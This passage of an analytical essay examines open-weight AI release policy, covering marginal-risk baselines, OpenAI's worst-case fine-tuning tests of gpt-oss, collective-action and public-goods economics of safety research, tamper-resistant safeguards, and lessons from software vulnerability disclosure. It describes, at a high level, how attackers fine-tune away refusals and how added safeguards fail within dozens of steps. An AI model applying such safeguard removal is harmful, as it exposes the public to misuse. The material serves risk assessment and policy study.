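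The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration used the same approach in its July 2024 report on open weights. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions at that time or to rule them out permanently, and recommended that the government keep monitoring the risks.

Marginal risk is a good test of whether a single restriction would achieve anything. If a model only repeats what a library book contains, withholding it makes its users worse off and protects nobody. But the answer soon goes out of date. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had used open models to find software flaws automatically. By autumn 2026, GLM-5.3 could find unknown flaws in a browser and combine them into an attack.

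The answer also depends on the baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists several that developers could use, including human performance, the state of technology in an earlier year, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. A new model may add much risk compared with the technology of 2023 but almost none compared with a competitor's model from last month.

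### How OpenAI decided to release gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Before the release, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the larger model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the tests.

The researchers imagined an attacker who had technical expertise and at least a million dollars for computing but could not train such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for answering harmful requests until it refused almost none. Then they trained one version on biology problems, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking challenges.

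OpenAI concluded in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that the altered model would not reach the level it calls "High" capability. In biology, that level means giving beginners meaningful help to create a known biological threat. OpenAI also concluded that the release would not significantly advance the biological abilities of open models.

On biology tests by the non-profit SecureBio, the altered model did about as well as o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below High. It scored about three to five points more than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It was generally the most capable open model at biology, though on most of OpenAI's tests another open model came close to gpt-oss without its browser.

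Training the model on hacking challenges improved it very little, and it still performed worse than o3. On OpenAI's simulated networks, every model scored zero unless the testers gave it hints.

The comparison probably exaggerated what gpt-oss added, because the researchers did not fine-tune the other open models in the same way, although an attacker could have. But this also means that OpenAI did not know how dangerous the existing models could become, so the baseline was uncertain.

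Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological risk, but that its marginal risk was low enough to support a release. They also warned that a series of open releases could gradually reach High capability without any single large step, which is the main objection to judging releases by marginal risk.

### Ten small steps

Suppose a government lets developers release any model that adds no more than 1 percentage point to the yearly chance of a disaster. Ten releases that each add 0.5 points would all pass, but together they would add 5 points. If nothing lowered the risk, a 5% yearly chance would mean a 64% chance of at least one disaster within 20 years.

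The rule fails because its baseline moves. If Rₖ is the risk after release k, the rule requires

Rₖ − Rₖ₋₁ ≤ 1,

which allows the total to grow forever. A rule with a fixed baseline would require Rₖ − R₀ ≤ 1, and the third release would break it by bringing the total to 1.5.

Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, call the fixed baseline "pre-AI" and the moving one "post-AI". They found that developers don't consistently specify which they use. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that with a moving baseline, small increases in risk can add up unnoticed, and recommends deciding how much risk is tolerable before assessing what each model adds. Tse and colleagues advise developers to periodically review the cumulative trend in risk.

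Developers can also get around a limit on each release by splitting a large increase in risk across several releases. A model that adds 2 points of risk would fail, but four successive versions that add 0.5 each would pass. The essay *marginal risk is bs*, posted on the forum LessWrong, makes this point and also argues that the number of developers matters. If ten companies each raise the risk by 1% in a month, the total rises by 10%.

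The problem gets worse when companies use each other's models as the baseline for their own safeguards. According to Williams and colleagues, at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety policies by October 2025 referred in some form to marginal risk relative to competitors. OpenAI's policy allowed it to relax safeguards if a competitor released a similarly capable model without comparable ones. This was allowed only if it did not meaningfully increase overall risk and OpenAI remained more protective than the competitor.

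Williams and colleagues compare this with a man who works in five asbestos mines, when exposure in any two of them is enough to give him cancer. Each mine's owner can truthfully say that the man would have become ill even without that mine. Some courts would still hold all five owners responsible, because otherwise nobody would be.

One reply to the accumulation argument is that the risks of similar models can't simply be added together. An attacker needs only one capable model, so if ten developers release equivalent ones, the first may add 0.5 points and the other nine almost nothing. A commenter on the LessWrong essay gives an extreme example with superintelligent systems, in which the first developer creates most of the danger and a third raises the chance of catastrophe only from 86.4% to about 89.3%.

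This reply is right about copies but not about improvements, because a release that is more capable than the last can add new risk. Even equivalent models may add to the risk. Williams and colleagues note that criminals may not know which model is most dangerous or may struggle to run it, and that they can do more damage with two models that have different strengths than with either alone.

Another reply is that defences also improve. If defenders remove 0.3 points of risk between one release and the next, ten releases add about 2 points instead of 5. If they remove 0.5, the total doesn't grow. This is the best reply for cyberattacks but is weaker for biology.

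The last reply is that a limit on total risk would be hard to apply in practice, because nobody can measure a 0.5-point change in the chance of a disaster. Williams and colleagues agree that marginal risk is usually easier to measure. But a developer can instead set a fixed limit on a model's abilities, as OpenAI did with its High level. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests setting such limits well below the level of human experts for open models, perhaps halfway. A fixed limit is crude, but it doesn't change when a competitor releases a model.

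The accumulation argument is therefore a sound criticism of the moving baseline, but it doesn't establish that total risk has risen by any particular amount. Models' abilities have certainly grown. Every model OpenAI tested in August 2025 failed on its simulated networks without hints, and by July 2026 the open-weight Kimi K3 had completed a 32-step attack on a different simulated network.

### One mistaken release is enough

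Small steps can add up even if every developer judges its own model correctly. Developers also make mistakes, and the more developers there are, the more likely it is that at least one will release a model it shouldn't. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), by the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, analyses situations in which any one of several well-meaning people can take an action that affects everyone. Each person estimates whether the action would do more good than harm, and acts if the estimate is positive. Since one person is enough, the most optimistic estimate determines whether anyone acts, and that estimate is likely to be too optimistic.

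Consider ten developers that could each release a model with a certain dangerous ability. Releasing it would be a mistake, and each has a 5% chance of making that mistake. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The chance that at least one releases is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

With 20 developers, the chance that at least one wrongly releases a harmful model is 64%, even if none of them is reckless. When releasing a model would be good, society misses out only if every developer wrongly holds back. Errors therefore lead to too many releases much more often than too few, at least among developers that want to release whatever seems beneficial.

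The assumption of independence is doubtful. Developers use many of the same tests and read the same research, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose a shared test has a 4% chance of missing the danger, and all ten developers release the model if it does. If each developer's total chance of error is still 5%, the chance of at least one release falls from 40% to about 14%. But the chance that all ten are wrong rises from practically zero to 4%.

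A release by one company also makes the problem worse by putting pressure on its competitors to follow. Some developers are also less careful than others, and if one of the ten has a 30% chance of releasing the model, the chance of at least one release rises from 40% to 56%. The 40% figure is useful as a warning that the risk grows with the number of developers, but it is not a forecast.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position give some weight to what others in the group think. They could share their evidence, take a vote or ask themselves why nobody else has acted. A developer that finds nine competitors holding back a similar model should suspect that it has missed something. But it may not know whether they are worried about safety or protecting their revenue. And if the nine are too cautious, deferring to them would deprive the public of a useful model.

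### Restraint as a weakest-link good

When a developer holds back a dangerous model, everyone is safer, so restraint is a public good. How much safety restraint provides depends on how the developers' efforts combine. In 1983, the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three possibilities, in which the amount everyone enjoys is the sum of the individual contributions, the smallest contribution or the largest.

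| Type | Amount provided | Everyday example | Example with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed | x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ | Money for street lighting | Fewer everyday frauds |
| Weakest-link | min(x₁, …, xₙ) | Dikes around a low island | Keeping a dangerous ability from the public |
| Best-shot | max(x₁, …, xₙ) | Shooting down a single missile | Finding a fix for a software flaw |

On Hirshleifer's island, each family builds the dike along its own stretch of coast, and the sea comes in wherever the dike is lowest. Withholding a dangerous ability works in much the same way. If five developers would wait 12, 12, 10, 9 and 2 months before releasing it, the public gets it after two months. Everyone would have three times as long to prepare if the least careful developer waited six months, but no extra time if one of the most careful waited 24 months instead of 12.

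Hirshleifer was fairly hopeful about weakest-link goods. A family's low dike can't be offset by its neighbours' high ones, so the family has less reason to free ride than it would if everyone's contributions were added together. A family that neglects its dike also floods its own house, whereas a developer that releases too early may gain customers and reputation while most of the harm falls on others. So although safety depends on the least restrained developer, as with a weakest-link good, developers lack the incentive that makes such goods easier to provide.

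This also explains why the argument that a competitor has already released something similar is so persuasive. Once one developer has released a model with a single well-defined ability, restraint by others seems pointless, and that is nearly true. For everyday misuse, restraint is closer to a summed good, where each developer's contribution adds to the total, because another easy-to-use model without safeguards can bring in new offenders even if better models exist.

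### Hardin's pasture and Ostrom's conditions

The ecologist Garrett Hardin described the incentive to overuse a shared resource in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). Suppose ten herders share a pasture. An extra cow earns its owner $100 but eats grass that would have been worth $15 to each of the ten. The owner gains $85, but the group loses $50. Every herder has the same reason to add cows, and together they ruin the pasture. Hardin thought that only private ownership or outside coercion could prevent this.

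Hardin also applied the argument to pollution, where people put something harmful into a shared resource instead of taking something out. His account of incentives can therefore apply to open weights even if the harm is a public bad and no resource is used up.

Elinor Ostrom replied, in Garrido-Merchán's summary, that Hardin had described a pasture open to everyone, while most real commons belong to a limited community with its own rules. She found irrigation systems, fisheries and alpine pastures that communities had managed for centuries without selling them or handing them to the state. She drew eight design principles from the successful cases. The most important for open weights are clear boundaries, monitoring and graduated sanctions, which start small and become harsher for repeated or serious offences.

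These conditions look very different for the people who use released weights and for the developers who decide whether to release them.

| Condition | Users of released weights | Developers of leading models |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | None, since anyone can get a copy | Fairly clear, because few can afford the training |
| Monitoring | Very limited, since people can run models in private | Possible, because releases are public and outsiders can test the models |
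| Graduated sanctions | Sites can remove uploads, but not copies | Governments could restrict contracts, chips or sales |

For users, the comparison with Ostrom's villages fails at the first condition, because nobody can take back a downloaded file the way a village can stop a member who breaks the rules from using the irrigation canal. Tse and colleagues discuss hidden marks in a model's weights or output that would help trace altered copies, but these are harder to maintain in an open model than in one kept on the developer's own servers. Police can still punish a criminal they catch, as they could before open models existed.

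Shared management is at least conceivable for developers. Perhaps a few dozen companies could release a leading model, and they follow each other's work closely. But several of Ostrom's other principles would be hard to meet. In the successful communities she studied, most people affected by the rules could help change them, whereas the clinics and households that suffer from misuse have no say in a developer's release policy. Those communities also had cheap, quick ways to settle disputes, and governments left them free to organise. Chinese and American developers share no court or regulator, and competition authorities might object if rivals agreed to withhold products.

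Ostrom's last principle is that large systems need several layers of organisation, as when villages manage their own canals and a wider association manages the river. AI could have a similar arrangement, with companies, hosting sites and national governments each enforcing part of the rules. But a single careless developer can release a model with a dangerous ability, so rules that cover nine countries out of ten may achieve little if a capable developer is based in the tenth.

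The group of developers may not stay small either. As chips and training methods improve, the cost of training a model with a given ability falls, and more groups can afford it. Twenty companies might agree on which abilities to withhold, but agreement would be much harder among 2,000, and each newcomer would add another chance of a mistaken release.

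## Why safety research is undersupplied

A developer can protect the public by holding back a dangerous model, or by finding a way to make models safer and publishing it. A published method is a public good, like released weights, but someone has to pay for the researchers' time and chips.

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, explains why companies are likely to spend too little on safety research. A company that develops a safety method pays the whole cost, while competitors and the public get much of the benefit, so each company has a reason to free ride on the others' research.

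Suppose a method for catching a model's dangerous mistakes costs $10 million to develop, saves each of eight developers $3 million, and prevents $40 million of harm to other people. Its total value is $64 million, so it easily passes Samuelson's test, but a developer that paid for it alone would lose $7 million. The eight could agree to split the bill. But if the method cost $30 million, they would lose money even by splitting it, because together they would save only $24 million and nobody pays them for preventing harm to others.

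One very large developer might itself gain more than $10 million from the method, and would then pay for it even if everyone else used it free. The economist Mancur Olson called a group with such a member "privileged", and Blomquist and colleagues think powerful states could play this role for AI safety.

A developer can also keep its safety method secret and use it to attract customers. Secrecy gives the developer a better reason to invest, but competitors then have to repeat the work or do without it. In Fortune (2025), Stella Biderman of the non-profit EleutherAI complains that leading companies have the resources to study safer training data but reveal very little about what they do.

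### Safety work that also improves the product

Some safety research makes models more capable. Blomquist and colleagues call this the "safety-capability paradox". A better understanding of how a model works, for example, can help a developer find dangerous behaviour and also build a stronger model. They divide safety work roughly as follows:

| Fairly separate from capability | Closely tied to capability |
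|---|---|
| Tools that detect harmful content | Technical alignment research |
| Safety tests and audits | Evaluations that need advanced reasoning |
| Incident response and documentation | Making systems more reliable |
| Shutdown mechanisms and access controls | Methods for overseeing very capable models |

The main worry about the overlap between safety and capability research is that countries will refuse to share work that could strengthen a rival. The overlap also affects who pays for safety research. A company has a commercial reason to make its model more reliable, because customers want that, but less reason to write an incident procedure that its competitors can copy. The shortage is therefore probably worst for safety work that doesn't otherwise improve the product. The overlap also makes safety spending hard to measure, since a company can describe almost any improvement as safety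 research.

Blomquist and colleagues also warn that calling safety a global public good may discourage private investment. If everyone expects companies to give their safety methods away, the companies have less reason to develop them. The label may also make it easier for leading developers to treat safety as everyone's responsibility rather than particularly theirs. These are good reasons to be careful with the label, but they don't weaken the economic argument. Developers can still be responsible for safety that benefits everyone, just as a factory's owner is responsible for smoke that harms the whole town.

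### What companies pay for

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which companies do have reason to pay for safety. A provider sells access to a language model, and several competing firms, such as travel agencies with chatbots, build products on it. If a chatbot gives customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The agency can train the model further on its own data or pay the provider for a safer model.

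The provider moves first and decides how much safety data to collect. It then negotiates a fee with each firm. Each firm decides how much safety data of its own to add, and finally the firms compete for customers. A firm's cost for each unit it sells is

c = a + b/Sᵝ, with S = k + (n + 1)ᵖ.

S is the safety level of the firm's product, k is the firm's own safety data and n is the provider's. The exponent p, between 0 and 1, reflects how well the provider's general data suits the firm's particular task. The cost of accidents that more training could prevent is b/Sᵝ, where β sets how fast that cost falls as S rises. The term a covers all other costs.

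Tsoy finds that the firms generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because part of what a firm gains from a safer chatbot comes from taking its rivals' customers. With five firms, fairly similar products (0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical) and β = 1, the formulas give a safety level about 1.9 times the one that would maximise industry profit. If one also counts what customers gain as buyers, the level is only about 9% too high, and with less similar products (0.5) it is about 3% too low. These comparisons leave out the direct harm that accidents do to customers, so a level that is too high by these measures may not be too high for society.

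The provider's problem is different because its safety work helps every firm at once, but each firm keeps part of the gain when it negotiates the fee with the provider. Suppose ten firms each want a safety level of 8, the provider gets half of what each firm gains, p is 0.5, and a unit of data costs everyone 1.

| | Provider decides | Best for the industry | Free model, no further safety work by its developer |
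|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's safety data | 5.25 | 24 | 0 |
| Each firm's own safety data | 5.5 | 3 | 7 |
| Safety level | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Total spending | 60.25 | 54 | 70 |

The provider collects less than a quarter of the amount of data that would be best for the industry. Safety doesn't suffer in this example, because the firms make up the difference, but each of the ten pays for work the provider could have done once for all of them. They would all be better off if they paid the provider to collect more. Tsoy points out that they won't do so in separate negotiations, since each firm would benefit from the others' payments.

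### When the model is free

Tsoy's main model has no open weights, but an appendix considers them in two roles. In one, the firms keep paying for the provider's model but could switch to an open one. This option lets them negotiate a lower fee but doesn't change how much the provider spends on safety. The open model's value to a firm doesn't depend on how safe the provider's model is, so extra safety still earns the provider the same extra money.

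In the other case, the firms use the open model. Its developer collects no fee from them and is assumed to do no further safety work. The last column of the table applies Tsoy's formula to this case. The ten firms still reach a safety level of 8, but spend 70 to do so.

Making the model free lowers the level of safety itself if there are enough firms for a paid provider to do all the safety work. With 100 firms that each gain as much from safety as before, a paid provider would reach a level of about 11.7 and the firms would add nothing. With a free model, the firms would stop at 8, and their preventable accidents would cost 46% more.

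Real open developers do some safety work without a fee, because many sell hosting or chips and all have a reputation to lose. One of the ten firms could also publish its safer version for the other nine. But like the developer with the $10 million method, it would then be paying for something its competitors get free.

Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks and considers only mistakes that cost the firms money, so the results are much less reassuring about misuse. Competition can make models much safer for customers while doing very little to protect anyone else. A travel agency loses customers when its chatbot gives bad advice, but not when a stranger uses the same model to attack a hospital. The stranger wants a model with fewer safeguards, and the hospital isn't a party to any of the negotiations.

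### How much safety research there is

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) counted papers on generative AI from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. It classified 1,178 of the 9,439 papers, or one in eight, as research on safety and reliability. With credit for joint papers divided among the institutions involved, such research made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'.

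A share of one in eight doesn't by itself show that there is too little safety research. A car maker might spend 2% of its budget on brakes and make excellent brakes. Safety research is undersupplied if another dollar spent on it would prevent more than a dollar of harm, which could be true at a 50% share or false at 5%. Papers are also a poor measure of effort, because one may take a week and another a year of computing time, and companies don't publish everything they learn. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that public output fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, which may be holding papers back for competitive reasons.

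The count also leaves out Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu, which now release most of the leading open models.

Most of the companies' safety papers deal with alignment, which means training a model to behave as intended, or with testing. Alignment research has helped to sell models because it produced the methods that made chatbots follow instructions. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' covered topics that Strauss and colleagues consider risky once a model is in use, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. The companies published about eight papers on misinformation, and the universities published 53.

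Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives, because a company that documents harm from its own product may help people sue it. They also blame a preoccupation with existential risk. The two explanations lead to opposite conclusions about undersupply. If companies neglect present harms that could lead to lawsuits in order to study distant catastrophes, they are still doing some of the research that customers don't pay for. The 4% figure is also uncertain, since it comes from a keyword search of titles and abstracts, which would miss a paper on emotional dependence that used none of the chosen words.

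### What open weights contribute to research

A developer that releases weights also supplies material for safety research, whether or not it does any itself. Interpretability researchers, for example, try to explain how a model arrives at its answers. They record the activity of units inside the model as it reads a sentence, then switch some off to see how the answer changes. Outsiders can't do this with a closed model because an ordinary interface returns only text.

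Closed developers can study their own models in this way, but open weights let many more people do it. Because weights are non-rival, a hundred teams can examine the same model and check each other's results. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, which let independent researchers study a model close to the best of its time. Any estimate of a release's value should include this benefit, though the developer isn't paid for it.

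Some safety research needs more than a model's weights. To learn how training data affects a model's abilities, researchers have to train models from scratch, which requires data, code and a lot of computing power. Biderman told Fortune that public research of this kind is rare because most universities and non-profits can't afford it. Fully open projects such as Pythia and OLMo help more with this research than Kimi or Qwen.

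Weights don't show how people use a model. Strauss and colleagues want companies to give outside researchers access to records of real use, but when people run an open model on their own machines, even the developer has no such records. Casper and colleagues also note that some major open developers don't consistently promise not to take legal action against good-faith safety researchers, and a few have licence terms or technical barriers that hinder their work.

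### Safeguards that survive fine-tuning

Research on durable safeguards is a good test of the theory because nearly all the benefit goes to people other than the developer's customers. A developer that releases weights openly needs protection that remains in the weights after fine-tuning, which current safeguards don't provide.

Most attempts to protect models against hostile fine-tuning have added the defences after the main training. Casper and colleagues report that such defences have repeatedly failed within dozens of fine-tuning steps, and that even the best last only several hundred when other researchers attack them. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper called progress on these methods extremely limited.

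Removing dangerous material from the training data has worked better. A model that never learned a subject has no hidden knowledge for an attacker to recover. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers from EleutherAI, Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) trained models after filtering out material related to biological threats. According to AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, the filtering was more than ten times as effective against hostile fine-tuning as defences added afterwards, and did not significantly reduce the models' general performance. Casper and colleagues add that it took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, though it also removed many harmless documents.

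Anthropic, a closed developer, got a more modest result from filtering its training data. A medium-sized model's score on questions about harmful subjects fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed about a third of the model's advantage over chance, while its results on standard tests hardly changed.

Filtering has several weaknesses:

- A model that knows nothing about a subject can still use a textbook or a web page that someone gives it.
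- Filtering seems to work for whole fields of science but not for general tendencies, such as rudeness or a willingness to help with crime.
- In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge, so it may be impossible to remove one side's without the other's.
- An attacker with enough data can teach the subject again. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, although suitable data may be harder to get.

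OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material from gpt-oss's training data, but Wallace and colleagues tested an implementation of filtering on gpt-oss and found it ineffective. Casper and colleagues can't say exactly why results on filtering differ, partly because developers publish so little about how much they filter.

### Knowledge in removable parts

Filtering produces one model with one set of abilities, so a developer that wants to offer virology to a vaccine laboratory but not to the public would have to train two models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to get both versions from a single training run. Most of the researchers work at the company AE Studio, and they collaborated with Anthropic.

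They added small modules to every layer of the model, one for each sensitive subject. A layer's output is

y = E₁(x) + m₂E₂(x) + m₃E₃(x) + m₄E₄(x) + m₅E₅(x),

where x is the layer's input, E₁ is the large shared part and E₂ to E₅ are the modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. When the model trains on a virology paper, it always updates the virology module but updates the shared part only some of the time. Most of the specialist knowledge therefore collects in the module, and the developer can later delete it. Four modules allow 16 versions of the model.

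Roland and colleagues trained models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. At every size, deleting a module worked about as well as filtering the subject out from the start. Training five separately filtered models would have taken five times as much computing power.

The method removed knowledge better than filtering did when the researchers labelled only half of the training data. They measured how well each model could still predict text on the subjects it was supposed to lack. The filtered models did as well as an ordinary model 85% of the way through its training, because they had learned from the unlabelled documents. The models with deleted modules did as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through. This difference matters because no developer can label trillions of words perfectly. But 60% is still far from zero, although part of it is general knowledge of language rather than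 of virology.

Roland and colleagues suggest that developers could delete a model's sensitive modules before publishing its weights. In a July essay on Anthropic's website, Dario Amodei called this work a promising way to make open models safer.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading open model, has about 600 times as many weights as the largest model in the experiments. The researchers measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could carry out dangerous tasks, and did not study how well the separation persists when a developer trains the model to follow instructions. Their simulated attacker had only a small amount of data, and they expect a better-equipped one to recover part of the missing knowledge, as it could with a filtered model.

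### Who has reason to pay

The modular method has a commercial use, which probably helps explain why a closed developer supported it. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company wants to limit sensitive knowledge to trusted users without training a separate model for each group. A company could charge for that access. Other developers could use the published method to make open models safer, but that would be a side benefit. Anthropic has not used the method in any of its production models and isn't sure it ever will.

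*Deep Ignorance* came from a government institute, a non-profit and a university, as the theory predicts for work with little commercial value. But two projects are far too few to prove the pattern.

Casper and colleagues list 16 open problems in five areas, and say that private companies currently have limited incentives to develop strong safeguards for open models. They add that the work is risky for academics and offers little reward, since any safeguard will fail against enough tampering. The incentives are weaker in some of the five areas than in others.

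| Area | What researchers still need | Who may gain enough to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Filters that remove dangerous material and little else | Closed developers that sell restricted knowledge to vetted customers |
| Resistance to tampering | Protection that survives many kinds of alteration | Hardly any company, as outsiders get most of the benefit |
| Tampering tests | Agreed ways to find out how dangerous an altered model can become | Governments, and developers with a reputation to protect |
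| Staged release | Secure ways to share part of a model first | Developers that can charge for access in the meantime |
| Tracing models | Marks that survive fine-tuning, and ways to identify a model's origin | Hosting sites with rules to enforce, developers with licences to enforce |

Casper and colleagues also checked what developers reported about the most downloaded open models of 2025, taking one model or family from each of ten organisations. Six said at least something about selecting training data for safety. Only OpenAI reported testing what an attacker could do by fine-tuning its model. None mentioned staged release, ways to trace copies or training the model to resist tampering.

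A developer may have done such work without reporting it, and there was no reliable defence against tampering to adopt. The lack of reported testing is harder to excuse, because researchers already knew how to fine-tune a model for harmful purposes and measure the result, yet nine of the ten organisations did not report doing so. This is better evidence of undersupply than the share of papers, because such testing is a known and useful precaution that mostly benefits outsiders.

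Open developers do have one selfish reason to improve their safeguards. Casper and colleagues argue that effective safeguards could prevent a backlash against open models. But if governments decided against restrictions, every open developer would benefit, including those that had spent nothing on safety, so developers could free ride here too.

Public money can pay for the discovery of a durable safeguard, which is a best-shot good because one success is enough for everyone. Using the safeguard is closer to a weakest-link good, because an attacker can choose any capable model that lacks it. If the safeguard is filtering training data, each developer would have to lose some harmless documents and accept that its model can no longer answer some legitimate questions. A competitor that skipped the filtering could offer customers a slightly more knowledgeable model.

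## Comparison with published software vulnerabilities

Security researchers have argued for decades over when to publish information that helps both attackers and defenders, and people who disagree about open weights often borrow their arguments. When OpenAI held back the larger versions of its GPT-2 model in 2019, it called the gradual release "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, interviewed one of two students who had replicated GPT-2 and published their version. The student objected that OpenAI was waiting several months, while people who find a software flaw often wait only about a month.

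### How researchers disclose a flaw

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an attacker do something they shouldn't be able to do, such as read other people's files. Someone who finds one can tell the vendor, meaning the company or volunteers who maintain the program, or can tell everyone. In coordinated disclosure, the finder does both, in this order:

1. The finder reports the flaw to the vendor in private.
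2. A deadline starts to run, usually 90 days.
3. The vendor writes a patch, an update that removes the flaw, and sends it to users.
4. The finder publishes the details when the deadline passes or, if the patch came early, about 45 days after the patch.

The 90-day and 45-day waits are a longstanding convention in the software industry, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The 45-day wait gives users time to install the patch before attackers can read how the flaw works.

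Under full disclosure, the finder of a flaw publishes the details immediately, sometimes with working attack code and before any patch exists. Supporters argue that vendors delay repairs until they are forced to act, and that users can take precautions only against flaws they know about. Opponents reply that most users can do little without a patch, while attackers can exploit the flaw the same day.

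### Why a deadline helps

A vendor pays for a patch, but its customers suffer most of the losses from an attack, so the vendor has too little reason to hurry. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) treats the timing of disclosure as a way to correct this externality. In the paper's model, a planner acting for the public decides how long a flaw stays private, and the vendor decides when to release the patch. The planner does better with a deadline short enough to make the vendor work faster than with permanent secrecy or immediate publication.

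Suppose a patch that takes T days costs a software vendor $1 million divided by T, because working faster takes more engineers. While the flaw is secret, the few attackers who have found it themselves do $1,000 of damage a day. After publication, the damage is $20,000 a day until the patch is ready. The vendor bears a tenth of the damage in either case and chooses the patch date that minimizes its total cost.

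| Policy | Patch ready after | Cost of the patch | Damage before the patch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never publish | 100 days | $10,000 | $100,000 | $110,000 |
| Publish after 32 days | 32 days | $31,000 | $32,000 | $63,000 |
| Publish immediately | 22 days | $45,000 | $447,000 | $492,000 |

With the deadline, the vendor would rather finish on time than pay a tenth of the much larger damage that follows publication. Immediate publication makes the vendor work even faster, but leaves customers exposed for three weeks.

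The table assumes that everyone installs the patch on the day it appears. If 40% of users haven't installed it, publishing the details exposes them to 40% of the higher damage, or $8,000 a day. A deadline therefore solves the problem of slow vendors but doesn't protect users who are slow to install the patch.

### Attacks before and after publication

An earlier study by Arora and other colleagues, based on records from the coordination centre CERT/CC and the SecurityFocus database, found that early disclosure led vendors to release patches sooner. The final version reported that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch on any given day.

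Even so, patches often arrive late. *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2012) cites a study of flaws disclosed between 2000 and 2007. Of those that vendors had patched, only 43% had a patch on the day of disclosure.

Bilge and Dumitras studied zero-day attacks, which use a flaw before anyone has disclosed it publicly. They searched records from 11 million computers running Symantec's security software for malicious files that had appeared before the flaws they exploited became public. They found 18 such flaws, which attackers had used for an average of 312 days before disclosure. For 15 of the 18 flaws, these early attacks affected fewer than 1,000 of the computers. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose between twofold and 100,000-fold.

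The upper figure is less reliable than it looks because the researchers counted downloads of the malicious files before disclosure, but detections by antivirus software afterwards. Attacks on patched computers also fail, so damage must have risen by less than the number of attempts. But the change of measure alone would be hard pressed to explain even a hundredfold increase.

Patches can also attract attackers. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, used 14 honeypots, which are computers connected to the internet as bait. Nobody had a legitimate reason to contact them, so attacks were easy to recognise. The researchers recorded traffic over nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003, and matched it with 328 known flaws. Attacks fell when a vendor patched a flaw that was already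 public, but jumped and then gradually declined when the flaw had been secret. The jump probably happened because attackers can compare the old program with the new one, work out what the patch repairs, and attack people who haven't installed it. Honeypots can't show attacks aimed at a particular organisation, so this result applies mainly to indiscriminate attacks.

These studies compare attacks before and after a flaw became public. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, a 2015 paper by Sam Ransbotham and Sabyasachi Mitra, instead compares full disclosure with limited disclosure. Under full disclosure, attacks started earlier and reached more targets, but the total volume was about the same. Attack activity also ended sooner, as Ransbotham and Mitra (2016) add in *Should people who discover a software vulnerability make the information public?*

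The findings are compatible because publication leads to attacks under either practice, and full disclosure makes them happen earlier, when fewer users have a patch. Ransbotham and Mitra found a stronger effect in periods when researchers reported many flaws at once, perhaps because attackers pick times when security staff are overstretched. This is some evidence that defenders' time is a shared safety margin.

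### Three conditions for publishing

Shevlane and Dafoe ask when published knowledge does more for defenders than for attackers. Their framework has many parts, but three conditions do most of the work, and they apply to any kind of dangerous knowledge:

1. **A fix exists.** Defenders can turn the knowledge into protection that works.
2. **The fix spreads quickly.** The people at risk can get it soon and at little cost.
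3. **Attackers would have got the knowledge anyway.** Keeping it secret would therefore have protected few people.

Shevlane and Dafoe think software flaws usually meet all three. A vendor can often write a patch in a few weeks and send it out through automatic updates, and people who search for flaws have a steady supply to find.

Publishing a weakness helps defenders less when the weakness is harder to fix than a software flaw. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which would have meant replacing the locks by hand in every building. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. Shevlane and Dafoe also describe criminals who faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone. The criminals exploited people's habit of recognising each other by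 voice, which is useful and which nobody can patch. Shevlane and Dafoe expected misuse of AI to exploit social habits like this more often than misuse of software flaws does, so they expected publication to help defenders less in AI than in computer security.

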